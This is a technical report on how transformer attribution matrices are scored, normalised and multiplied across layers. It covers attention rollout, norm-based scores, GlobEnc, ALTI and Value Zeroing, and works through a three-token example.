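# Normalising and composing attribution matrices across transformer layers

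## What an attribution matrix is and why layers are multiplied

A transformer is the type of neural network used in ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and revises those vectors in a series of layers. An attribution matrix is a table of scores for one layer. Each score estimates how much one token's vector before the layer contributed to a token's vector after it. Researchers multiply the matrices of successive layers to try to estimate how much each input token contributed to a vector many layers up.

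In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "attribution" to mean splitting a single prediction into contributions from the separate inputs. An attribution matrix splits the vectors inside the network in the same sort of way. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when somebody alters an input. So a token may have a high score even though deleting it would not change the model's answer.

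### Inside one layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Newer models change many details and keep the skeleton, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as two additions. Call a token's vector at a given depth its state, and write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The state $h_i^{(0)}$ is the input embedding, which depends on the token itself and not on its neighbours. Layer $\ell$ then computes

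$$\tilde h_i = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_i\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i).$$

Both steps keep the old vector and add their output to it. This is called a residual connection, and it links every token directly to its own earlier states.

Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between token positions. The model multiplies each state by learned matrices to get three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of each token $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's length. A softmax then exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total. Numbers of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The results are the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which for each $i$ are positive and add up to 1. What token $i$ receives is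 the weighted sum

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the product of the matrix that makes the value vector and the matrix that writes the result back. A head is one such computation with its own matrices. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, and their outputs add. The attention weight scales the value vector, so a weight of 0.67 on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing.

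Models that generate text from left to right also have a causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the attention score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. For example, the second token can receive information only from the first token and itself. BERT, the Google model used in much of the early attribution work, has no causal mask, so every token can receive information from every other token.

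The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a pair of learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It can transform a state a great deal, but it works on each position separately, so it brings in nothing from the other tokens. That is why a table of token-to-token scores usually starts from attention.

The two equations above leave out layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (Many newer models skip the subtraction.) The division is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain the standard workaround. If the standard deviation is held at its value for a given input, layer normalisation becomes a linear map plus a constant. This map applies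 only to that input, because the standard deviation changes with the input.

### Receivers in rows, sources in columns

An attribution matrix $A$ for a text of $n$ tokens has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Each row corresponds to a receiver, the token position whose new state is being explained, and each column to a source, a position whose earlier state contributed to it. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the score for the step from source $j$ to receiver $i$. Row $i$ therefore shows which positions contributed to the new state at $i$, and column $j$ shows which new states the earlier state at $j$ contributed to.

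The simplest candidate for an attribution matrix is the attention matrix averaged over heads. Analysts long used it this way, and *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) describes the usual assumption that the weight $a_{ij}$ represents the contribution of input $j$ to the new vector at $i$. Better scores also account for the value vectors, the residual connection and layer normalisation. The matrix has the same shape whichever score is used, and everything below applies to it.

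The order of the indices varies between papers, so it needs to be checked when moving from one to another. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, put the destination first and the source second, as this report does. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, put the source first. Barez and colleagues keep receivers in the rows of the attention matrix but store the token states as columns, so their update formula contains a transposed matrix. These conventions are equivalent, but transposing the matrices reverses the order in which they must be multiplied, and code that mixes the two index orders will run without errors and return wrong numbers.

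A small example will serve from here on. A text has three tokens, a, b and c, in that order, and the model has two layers and a causal mask. Some scoring method, it does not matter which, has produced these raw scores:

| Layer 1 | source a | source b | source c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **receiver a** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **receiver b** | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| **receiver c** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

| Layer 2 | source a | source b | source c |
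|---|---|---|---|
| **receiver a** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **receiver b** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **receiver c** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The mask produces the zeros above the diagonal. The 18 in the first table is the score for the step from b to b, so by this method, b's state after layer 1 comes mostly from b itself.

### Why one layer's matrix stops short of the input

In layer 1 the sources are the input tokens, so the first table shows each token's contribution directly. In layer 2 the sources are the states after layer 1. The score of 1 in the bottom row of the second table belongs to the state at position b, which already contains some information from token a, so the score doesn't measure the contribution of token b alone.

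Brunner and colleagues measured how fast the states mix in BERT. They ran 408 sentences through the model and took the gradient of each internal state with respect to each input token, which measures how strongly the state responds to a small change in that token. They then turned the sizes of these gradients into shares that add up to 1 for each state. The median share of a token in the state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, the largest contributor to 30% of the states was a token at another position.

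Despite those figures, Brunner and colleagues could still recover 93% of the input tokens from the last layer with a learned linear map. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would have left each token with under 2%. The measured amount of mixing also depends on the method. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, point to later measurements on BERT in which attention had a fairly small effect compared with the residual connection, which would mean less mixing than the gradients suggest. Some mixing still follows from the architecture, in both old and new models. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the initial embedding, which is free of context, from later states, which accumulate information from other tokens through the attention layers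 below.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) gives direct evidence that attention weights from a single upper layer are a misleading guide to which input tokens matter. The paper trained a six-layer model without a causal mask to predict whether the next verb of a sentence would be singular or plural. It ranked the input tokens by how much the probability of the right answer changed when each was replaced with a placeholder, then compared this ranking with the ranking by attention weight from the special token whose final state fed the classifier. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1 and between −0.11 and 0.29 in layers 2 to 6, with a wide spread from sentence to sentence. This is one small model on one task from 2020, so the exact values matter little now, but the sharp drop occurs at layer 2, where the sources are no longer input tokens.

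### What a product of two matrices adds up

The remedy is to follow the steps back. Suppose that each state after a layer is a weighted sum of the states before it, with the scores as weights. For layer 1 that means $h_k^{(1)} = \sum_j A^{(1)}_{kj} h_j^{(0)}$, and for layer 2 it means $h_i^{(2)} = \sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik} h_k^{(1)}$. Put the first into the second:

$$h_i^{(2)} = \sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik} \sum_j A^{(1)}_{kj}\, h_j^{(0)} = \sum_j \Big( \sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik} A^{(1)}_{kj} \Big) h_j^{(0)}.$$

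The bracketed expression is the weight of input token $j$ in the state of token $i$ after layer 2. By the definition of matrix multiplication, it is also entry $(i, j)$ of $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$.

Each term inside the bracket describes one path from $j$ to an intermediate position $k$ in layer 1 and from $k$ to $i$ in layer 2. The strength of a path is the product of its step scores, and the entry is the sum of the strengths of all paths from $j$ to $i$. Multiplying along a path makes sense if the scores are proportions. If half of one state comes from a second state, and a third of the second state comes from token a, then a sixth of the first state comes from a by this path. Abnar and Zuidema give this justification for attention rollout, their method for composing averaged attention matrices.

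In the running example, the influence of a on b after layer 2 is the sum of the strengths of the paths from a to b. One path stays at a in the first layer and crosses to b in the second, with strength 4 × 3 = 12. Another crosses to b in the first layer and stays there in the second, with strength 2 × 3 = 6. The path through c has strength 0 because the mask blocks the step from c back to b. The total is 18, which is also the result of multiplying row b of the second table by column a of the first, 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 0 × 1.

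The later layer's matrix goes on the left. Multiplying in the other order gives 2 × 5 + 18 × 3 = 64 for the same entry. That value corresponds to no chain of steps in the model, because this order would send a through layer 2 before layer 1.

The same argument applies to each further layer, so the product $A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ sums over all paths through $L$ layers. In an unmasked model with 100 tokens and 12 layers, there are $100^{11} = 10^{22}$ paths between one input token and one final state. That is too many to list, but eleven matrix multiplications sum over them all.

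### The assumption underneath

The path sum is algebraically exact, but its accuracy as a description of a transformer depends on the derivation's starting assumption that each state is a weighted sum of earlier states, with one number per pair of tokens. A real layer departs from this assumption in several places.

The attention weights depend on queries and keys, which are computed from the states, so a change in token a can alter how much c receives from b. The product treats the weights as constants and leaves this influence out.

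Then there is $W_{OV}$. What a head delivers is the source's state after a matrix has transformed it, and a single number cannot record where the resulting vector points. In their primer, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues work through a stripped-down model with two attention layers, one head each, and nothing else apart from the residual connections. With $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the two $W_{OV}$ matrices and $x$ for the input (a row vector, so the matrices act from the right), the output before the final prediction step is

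$$x + xW_1 + xW_2 + xW_1W_2.$$

That is also a sum over paths, and it is exact for this model. But each of its paths carries a matrix, and two paths can deliver vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel. If the table records only the vectors' sizes, the two contributions add instead of cancelling.

The MLP's output can't be split into contributions from each token without a further approximation, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. If one token contributes 3 to the function's input and another contributes −2, their sum is 1, and the function leaves it unchanged. Applying the function to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

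Abnar and Zuidema warn that composing attention matrices involves many simplifying assumptions. Biccari and colleagues list what the rollout product omits (value and output projections, normalisation, the MLP) and claim only that it describes how attention spreads mass among tokens. Sarpong and Commey argue that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, which seems right, but that doesn't make all assumptions equally harmless. In practice, the reliability of a composed matrix depends on how closely a weighted sum approximates the model's computation on the inputs being studied.

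Even if this picture is right, the two small tables don't settle which input token contributed most to c after layer 2. The mask allows six paths to c. Three start at a and pass through a, b or c, two start at b, and one stays at c throughout. The second table alone would give a and c 2 each and b 1. But the first table gives b a contribution of 18 to the state that enters layer 2 at position b, by far the largest number in either table, and the state at c already includes contributions from both a and b. The ranking therefore depends on whether that 18 is worth nine times the 2 in row c of the first table, or whether the two rows are on different scales.

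## Scoring token-to-token influence within one layer

The scoring method determines whether the 18 in row b and the 2 in row c are on the same scale. Vector lengths could have produced these numbers, since one receiver's vectors may be much longer than another's, but attention weights could not, because each row of attention weights adds up to 1. Researchers have proposed both kinds of score and several others. The scores differ mainly in how much of the layer they include.

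### Raw attention weights

The oldest score is the attention weight, averaged over the heads. With $H$ heads, and $a^{r}_{ij}$ for the weight in head $r$,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{r} a^{r}_{ij}.$$

The model already computes the attention weights, so the score takes almost no extra computation. It leaves out everything after the softmax: the value vectors, the output matrix, the residual connection, layer normalisation and the MLP. Averaging across heads also weights every head equally, even if one adds long vectors to the hidden states and another adds almost nothing.

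Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed that one layer's attention weights can be only loosely related to what a classifier uses. They trained a sentiment classifier with an added penalty for top-layer attention that differed from the words human annotators had marked as the reason for the label. They measured agreement with the annotators by AUC, roughly the percentage chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance level. The penalty raised the AUC of the top-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6. Two other attribution methods, which trace contributions through all the layers, moved only from 59.0 to 64.5 and from 58.5 to 58.4, giving little sign that the classifier relied more on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the computation they wanted to change continued in the lower layers,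 which the penalty did not reach.

### The length of what attention delivers

An attention weight is only a multiplier. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the vector it multiplies as well. Write $f_r(h_j)$ for what head $r$ makes of the state $h_j$, which is $W_{OV}h_j$ plus a constant. For a whole attention layer, the score is the Euclidean length (the norm) of everything that source $j$ sends to receiver $i$:

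$$A_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_{r} a^{r}_{ij}\, f_r(h_j) \Big\rVert.$$

The score sums the vectors from all heads before taking the length, so if two heads contribute opposite vectors from the same source token, those vectors cancel, as they do in the model.

Row c of the running example's first layer shows the difference this makes. Suppose the model has one head and two-entry vectors, and c's state before the layer is (1.5, 0). The attention weights and transformed vectors are as follows.

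| Source | Attention weight | $f(h_j)$ | Weighted vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | (0, 1.25) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| b | 0.1 | (0, −10) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| c | 0.1 | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Token a has an attention weight of 0.8, eight times that of b, but both tokens contribute vectors of the same length. If $f(h_a)$ had a length of 0.05 and the attention weights stayed the same, a would contribute a vector of length 0.04, one twenty-fifth the length of b's.

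Differences of this size occur in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In the head with the widest spread, the length of $f$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Averaged over all heads, the standard deviation of this length was 22% of its mean, so the correction is moderate for most pairs of tokens.

The correction is largest for a few special tokens. BERT places a separator token after each passage, and earlier work had found that heads put very large attention weights on it. The rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the special token at the start of the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Large weights thus tend to fall on short vectors, and the separator contributes much less than its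 attention weights suggest. This fits a finding by Clark and colleagues, cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, that changing the attention to the separator hardly affects BERT's predictions.

Common words follow a similar pattern. The length of $f$ had a rank correlation of 0.75 with a word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word, so rarer words tend to deliver longer vectors. The correlation for attention weights was only 0.06, so the weights alone don't show that common words such as "the" tend to contribute less in BERT.

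### Adding the residual connection and layer normalisation

The same team extended the score to the rest of the attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. The residual connection adds the receiver's old state to what attention delivers, so it changes only the diagonal of the matrix. Let $u_{ij}$ be the vector that source $j$ contributes to the sum at receiver $i$:

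$$u_{ij} = \sum_r a^{r}_{ij}\, f_r(h_j) \;\; (j \neq i), \qquad u_{ii} = \sum_r a^{r}_{ii}\, f_r(h_i) + h_i.$$

In the example, c's own contribution grows from (0.5, 0) to (2, 0). The lengths are now 1, 1 and 2, which form the bottom row of the running example's first table. The 18 in row b could arise the same way, if b's old state was a long vector that the residual connection carried over.

Layer normalisation comes next in BERT. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so subtracting the mean splits cleanly among the sources. The standard deviation is a single number for each receiver, and every source's term can carry it as a common divisor. With $u_i = \sum_j u_{ij}$, $m$ for the mean, $s$ for the standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned scale and shift,

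$$\mathrm{LN}(u_i) = \sum_j t_{ij} + \beta, \qquad t_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} - m(u_{ij})}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The score is $\lVert t_{ij} \rVert$. The split is exact for the given input, except that the team leaves out $\beta$, which belongs to no source.

Dividing by $s(u_i)$ scales all the scores in a row by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the sources in that row compare. Only subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$, which enlarges some entries of the vector and reduces others, can change that. The division does affect comparisons between rows. If b's summed vector is much larger than c's, the division removes much of that difference, and a score of 18 may no longer stand out.

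These formulas follow BERT's arrangement. Most current language models normalise each state before it enters attention, so $f$ acts on a normalised state and the old state is added unscaled. The same kind of split works for these models, but the experiments covered only BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative with the same design.

### GlobEnc and the second half of the layer

After the attention block, a BERT layer still has an MLP, a second residual connection and a second layer normalisation. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the score to the end of the layer. Write $y_i$ for the attention block's output at receiver $i$, that is $\mathrm{LN}(u_i)$, and $\gamma'$ for the scale of the second normalisation. The contribution of source $j$ becomes

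$$t'_{ij} = \frac{t_{ij} - m(t_{ij})}{s\big(y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(y_i)\big)} \odot \gamma',$$

and its length is the score.

Modarressi and colleagues drop the MLP's output from the numerator because it can't be split exactly among the sources, and they keep the part that the second residual connection carries past the MLP. They point out that the MLP still has some influence through the standard deviation, but this appears only in the divisor. That divisor, too, is the same for every source in the row, so the MLP can scale the whole of row c without changing how GlobEnc ranks sources such as a and b within it.

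Adding only the first normalisation to the score made it agree much less with gradient-based scores, but also adding the second, at the end of the layer, made the agreement slightly better than with neither. Modarressi and colleagues found that each normalisation's learned scale has a few entries more than three standard deviations from the mean, and that where the first has an unusually large entry, the second tends to have an unusually small one. They speculate that the two partly cancel. If so, a score that stops after the attention block includes a distortion that the second normalisation partly removes.

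### ALTI and the direction of the vectors

In the worked example, the vectors from a and b are (0, 1) and (0, −1). They cancel, so c's resulting vector is the same as it would be without them. A score based on length still gives each of them 1, and together they make up half of the row's total.

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), the method of Ferrando and colleagues in their paper on mixing, takes direction into account by comparing each source's vector with the output it helps to form. The distance is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries:

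$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik} \rVert_1\big)}.$$

The term $\lVert y_i \rVert_1$ is the distance from the zero vector to the output, so the difference in the numerator is how much closer source $j$'s vector is to the output than the zero vector is. If it is no closer, the source scores 0. The denominator makes each row add up to 1.

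The formula compares the source's vector with the output vector entry by entry. If the source's entry has the same sign as the output's and is no larger in magnitude, it counts in full towards the source's score. If it has the same sign but is larger, the excess counts against the source, as does any entry with the opposite sign. The formula then adds up these contributions and replaces a negative total with zero.

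For row c, again without normalisation, the output is (2, 0), at distance 2 from zero. The vectors from a and b are each at distance 3 from the output, so both score 0. Token c's own vector equals the output, so it gets the whole score and the row is 0, 0, 1.

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning plain length. First, token states in transformers tend to point in similar directions, while the transformed vectors are more spread out, particularly in the early layers, so the directions of the transformed vectors are informative. Second, a few entries of the states are disproportionately large, and they dominate Euclidean length because it squares every entry, which L1 distance does not do.

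ALTI covers the attention block but not the MLP. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation made a negligible difference, although it had mattered a great deal for the length-based score. The likely explanation is that L1 distance is less sensitive to the outlying entries, though neither paper tested this directly.

Because of the clipping at zero, a source that mainly pushes against the final output, for instance by suppressing a feature already present in the receiver's old state, scores 0, the same as a source that did nothing. A smaller problem is that the output $y_i$ contains learned constants that come from no token, and a source scores higher for pointing the same way as those constants.

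### Value Zeroing

*Value Zeroing* changes the computation and measures the effect, whereas the scores so far all divide up a computation that has already happened. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced it with the aim of covering the whole layer, including the MLP. The procedure for one source $j$ has three steps.

1. Replace $j$'s value vector with zeros in every head. Leave all queries, keys and attention weights as they were, and leave every state on the residual connection as it was.
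2. Compute the rest of the layer as usual, through both normalisations and the MLP.
3. Compare each receiver's new output $h_i^{\neg j}$ with its original output $h_i$ by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

$$A_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(h_i,\ h_i^{\neg j}\big).$$

Zeroing only the value vector of token $j$ removes what $j$ contributes and changes nothing else. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues against deleting the token from the layer's input because deletion also alters queries and keys. The attention weights among the remaining tokens would shift, and the score would measure a different pattern of attention from the one under study. The choice of cosine distance seems to matter little, since Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance gave the same pattern of results.

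In the worked example, zeroing a's value vector changes the output from (2, 0) to (2, −1). The cosine between the two is 0.89, so a scores 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. b also scores 0.11. Zeroing c's own value vector leaves (1.5, 0), which is shorter but points the same way, so c scores 0. Value Zeroing therefore divides the influence equally between a and b, whereas ALTI gave all of it to c.

Both answers are correct in a sense. The sum at c consists of c's own vector because the other two cancel, but removing either a or b alone would change the output. Value Zeroing removes sources one at a time, so it would not detect that removing both changes nothing. It can also give low scores to two sources that deliver the same information, when either would be enough.

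The zero for c follows from the design of Value Zeroing, which leaves the residual connection intact. The diagonal of its matrix therefore reflects only the attention that a token gives itself, not how much of the old state the layer carried over. This omission matters little when the question is which other tokens shape a state. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) used the method for that purpose, scoring every context word's influence on a target word layer by layer and rescaling the scores to add up to 1. Multiplying the matrices also requires the carried-over part, which has to come from another source.

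### The scores side by side

The last column below gives the scores of a, b and c in the worked row, with the normalisations and the MLP left out.

| Score | Components covered | Sign | Extra cost | Type | Worked row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | softmax only | positive, by the softmax | almost none | coefficient read from the model | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Norm of the attention output | plus value vectors and output matrix | non-negative, as a length | one vector per pair of tokens | decomposition | 1, 1, 0.5 |
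| Norm with residual and first normalisation | whole attention block | non-negative, as a length | one vector per pair | decomposition | 1, 1, 2 |
| GlobEnc | plus second residual and second normalisation; MLP only as a common divisor | non-negative, as a length | one vector per pair | approximate decomposition | 1, 1, 2 |
| ALTI | whole attention block | non-negative, by clipping | one vector and one distance per pair | decomposition, then a comparison with the output | 0, 0, 1 |
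| Value Zeroing | whole layer, with the residual connection held fixed | non-negative, as a distance | one rerun of the layer per source token | intervention | 0.11, 0.11, 0 |

The scores are never negative. The vectors they are computed from can oppose each other, as a's and b's do, but each method discards that information when it turns a vector into a number. The same opposing source can get a zero from ALTI and a high score from Value Zeroing.

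The memory and computation required depend on text length. For a passage of 122 tokens in BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 entries, a decomposition involves about 11 million numbers per layer. At 10,000 tokens it would involve about 77 billion, so long texts need code that processes the matrix in parts. Value Zeroing recomputes the layer once for each source token, because zeroing a source gives its scores for all receivers at once. Across all layers, this takes about as much computation as running the model once more for every token in the text.

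Gradients are more expensive still when they have to fill a matrix for every layer. Modarressi and colleagues timed one such method, which multiplies gradients by the states, on 256 short movie reviews. It took about two hours on a desktop graphics card, and all their attention-based and norm-based matrices together took five seconds. (Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a line from a baseline to the actual input, need many gradient computations where that method needs one.)

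The GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing papers each report that the new score outperforms older ones on the tests in that paper. By construction, Value Zeroing is the only method in the table that lets the MLP affect the relative scores of the sources in a row, but it doesn't measure how much of the old state survives. Only the scores that include the residual connection measure that.

### How much BERT's attention mixes tokens

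How much of the old state does survive? *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* answered this for 32 trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa. It defines a mixing ratio for each receiver:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} t_{ij} \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} t_{ij} \big\rVert + \lVert t_{ii} \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the length of the combined contribution from other tokens. The term $t_{ii}$ is the receiving token's contribution to itself, through the residual connection and through attention to its own position. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that a layer's attention block draws equally on other tokens and on the token itself. The team computed the ratio on the same Wikipedia passages, with some words masked as in BERT's training, and compared it with the values implied by the simpler scores. The averages, in per cent, were as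 follows.

| Score used for the ratio | BERT-large (24 layers) | BERT-base (12 layers) | RoBERTa-base (12 layers) | BERT-tiny (2 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.4 | 97.1 | 95.8 | 94.1 |
| Norms, attention only | 87.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 90.4 |
| Attention weights with half the credit fixed for the residual | 48.7 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Norms with the actual residual | 19.1 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 37.8 |
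| Norms with residual and first normalisation | 14.9 | 18.8 | 16.2 | 37.3 |

Measured by attention weights alone, almost all of a BERT-base state comes from other tokens. Less than a fifth does when the measure includes the residual connection and normalisation. The third row of the table uses Abnar and Zuidema's assumption in attention rollout that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, so its values are half of those in the first row. This assumption overstates the mixing by a factor of more than two in all of these models except the smallest.

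The average ratio varies little across training runs or collections of text. It was 17.5% over 25 copies of BERT-base that differed only in their random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and between 18.3% and 18.6% on three other collections of text. The ratio varies much more across tokens, with individual values in BERT-base ranging from 1.3% to 61.3% and tending to be higher in early layers than in late ones. A single residual share for the whole model would therefore be wrong for many tokens even if it were right on average.

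The team offers two reasons, besides the normalisation, why the mixing ratio is so low. The matrices that turn a state into a delivered vector tend to shrink it, to about 0.88 of its length in BERT-base by a rough estimate that assumes all heads have the same attention weights. Much of the attention weight also falls on tokens with short vectors, such as the separator. The shrinking explanation fits the BERT models quite well, since the estimated factor is 1.86 for BERT-tiny, which mixes most. It doesn't fit RoBERTa-base, where the factor is 1.30 but the mixing ratio is lower than in BERT-base, so something else must account for the low ratio there.

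The training task may be part of the explanation. BERT is trained to fill in masked words, and at most other positions the right answer is the word already there, so there is good reason to keep the old state. In the middle and late layers, the ratio was 19–30% for masked positions, against 15–20% for tokens overall. A model that generates text from left to right has to predict a new word at every position, so the BERT figures may well be too low for it, and its ratio needs to be measured separately.

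*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects to the ratio itself, because the old state carried by the residual connection has already been mixed in the layers below. Crediting that state to "preservation" therefore makes the network look less mixed than it is. This is a sound warning against reading 18.8% as the share of context in BERT's final states, since a ratio of about a fifth in each of 12 layers can add up to a great deal of mixing. The objection has less force against the ratio as a description of one layer, because the earlier mixing belongs in the matrices of the layers below.

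The mixing ratio also treats cancellation differently from the matrices. It adds up the vectors from other tokens before taking the length, so it is 0 in the worked row, where a and b cancel. The matrix takes the length of each vector separately, which gives a and b half of the row's total. Separate lengths always add up to at least the length of the sum, so in a matrix of these norms for BERT-base, other tokens will receive at least 18.8% of the credit on average, and more wherever their vectors partly cancel.

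## Normalising the scores of one layer

A score is a share of the credit only relative to some total. In the running example, row b of the first layer adds up to 20 and row c to 4, so the 18 in row b and the 2 in row c are shares of different totals. To normalise the scores, an analyst can divide them by the sum of their row, the sum of their column or the largest entry in the table. This choice determines which comparisons between scores remain possible.

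### Rows, columns and the largest entry

Row normalisation divides each score by the sum of its row:

$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{ik}}.$$

The two tables of the running example become

$$\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry is now the fraction of a receiver's new state that comes from one source. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) uses the same formula to turn raw compatibility scores between words into a distribution over each word's partners. Computing path strengths requires such fractions. Biccari and colleagues note that a product of row-stochastic matrices is itself row-stochastic, so each receiver's fractions still add up to 1 after the last layer.

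Normalising preserves ratios within a row but not between rows. The 18 was nine times the 2, but their normalised values are 0.9 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.8. Little is lost if row b is large because b's state is a long vector. Most current models rescale every state before the next attention layer reads it, so doubling a state's length doesn't change the vector it sends on. But if the row includes only what attention delivered, the total matters a great deal. A receiver that gets vectors whose lengths add up to 0.02 can have the same normalised row as one whose total is 20, which hides the fact that the layer barely changed the first receiver.

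Column normalisation gives the fraction of a source's output that went to each receiver. Column a of layer 1 adds up to 7, so a sends 57% of its credit to itself, 29% to b and 14% to c. This is useful for finding where a particular token's information went, but not for comparing sources, because the entries of a row then have different denominators. Tokens a and b each contributed 1 to c, yet after column normalisation a's entry is 2.7 times b's, only because b sent so much to itself. The causal mask also creates an artefact. The last token, c, can send only to itself, so its single entry becomes 1 whatever the score was.

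Dividing by the largest entry only rescales the matrix, so all ratios stay the same, including those between rows. The row sums of layer 1 become 0.22, 1.11 and 0.22. A single outlier can set the scale. If the largest entry in layer 1 had been 180 instead of 18, every other entry would be ten times smaller after division. That may be acceptable in a picture, but the entries are not proportions of anything.

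For pictures, people often use a variant called min-max normalisation, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. It would turn c's second-layer row (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) into (1, 0, 1), as if b had contributed nothing.

The fourth option normalises rows and columns alternately until each row and each column sums to 1, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. The procedure converges if all scores are positive. Every source then gets the same total credit, whether it is an influential word or an irrelevant one. The result retains only the differences between receivers in how they weight the sources. For example, two receivers with the rows (8, 2) and (4, 1) both take four times as much from the first source as from the second. Because they weight the sources in the same ratio, every entry becomes 0.5.

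With a causal mask the result is worse. Row a has one non-zero entry, which must be 1. Column a must also sum to 1, so its other entries must be 0. Row b then has only its own entry left, and the same reasoning applies to c. The only doubly stochastic matrix that the mask allows is therefore the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The procedure slowly approaches this matrix, in which no token receives anything from any other. Two further rounds change c's first-layer row from (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to about (0.09, 0.12, 0.80).

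| Divisor | Ratios that survive | What is lost | Row c of layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row sum | within a row | each receiver's total | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Column sum | within a column | each source's total | 0.14, 0.05, 1 |
| Largest entry | all | the overall unit | 0.06, 0.06, 0.11 |
| Rows and columns in turn | relative preferences only | both totals | 0, 0, 1 |

### How much credit the residual connection gets

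Dividing by the row sum assumes that the row includes everything that went into the receiver's new state. A row of attention weights leaves out the old state that the residual connection carries over. The usual remedy mixes the attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$:

$$\tilde A = (1-\alpha)\, I + \alpha A.$$

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, uses this general form, where $\alpha$ is the attention share and $1-\alpha$ is the residual share. Attention rollout sets both to one half. Implementations usually do this by adding the identity matrix to the head-averaged attention and dividing each row by its sum, as the open-source library InterpretDL does. Each attention row sums to 1 and the identity adds another 1, so dividing by 2 gives attention and the residual half the credit each.

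The same code gives wrong results for scores whose rows don't add up to 1. In the worked row for receiver c, attention delivered vectors of length 1, 1 and 0.5, and the old state had length 1.5. Adding 1 to the diagonal would give the old state a share of 1/3.5, or 29%. If the lengths were measured in units ten times smaller, as 10, 10 and 5, the same code would give the old state only 4%.

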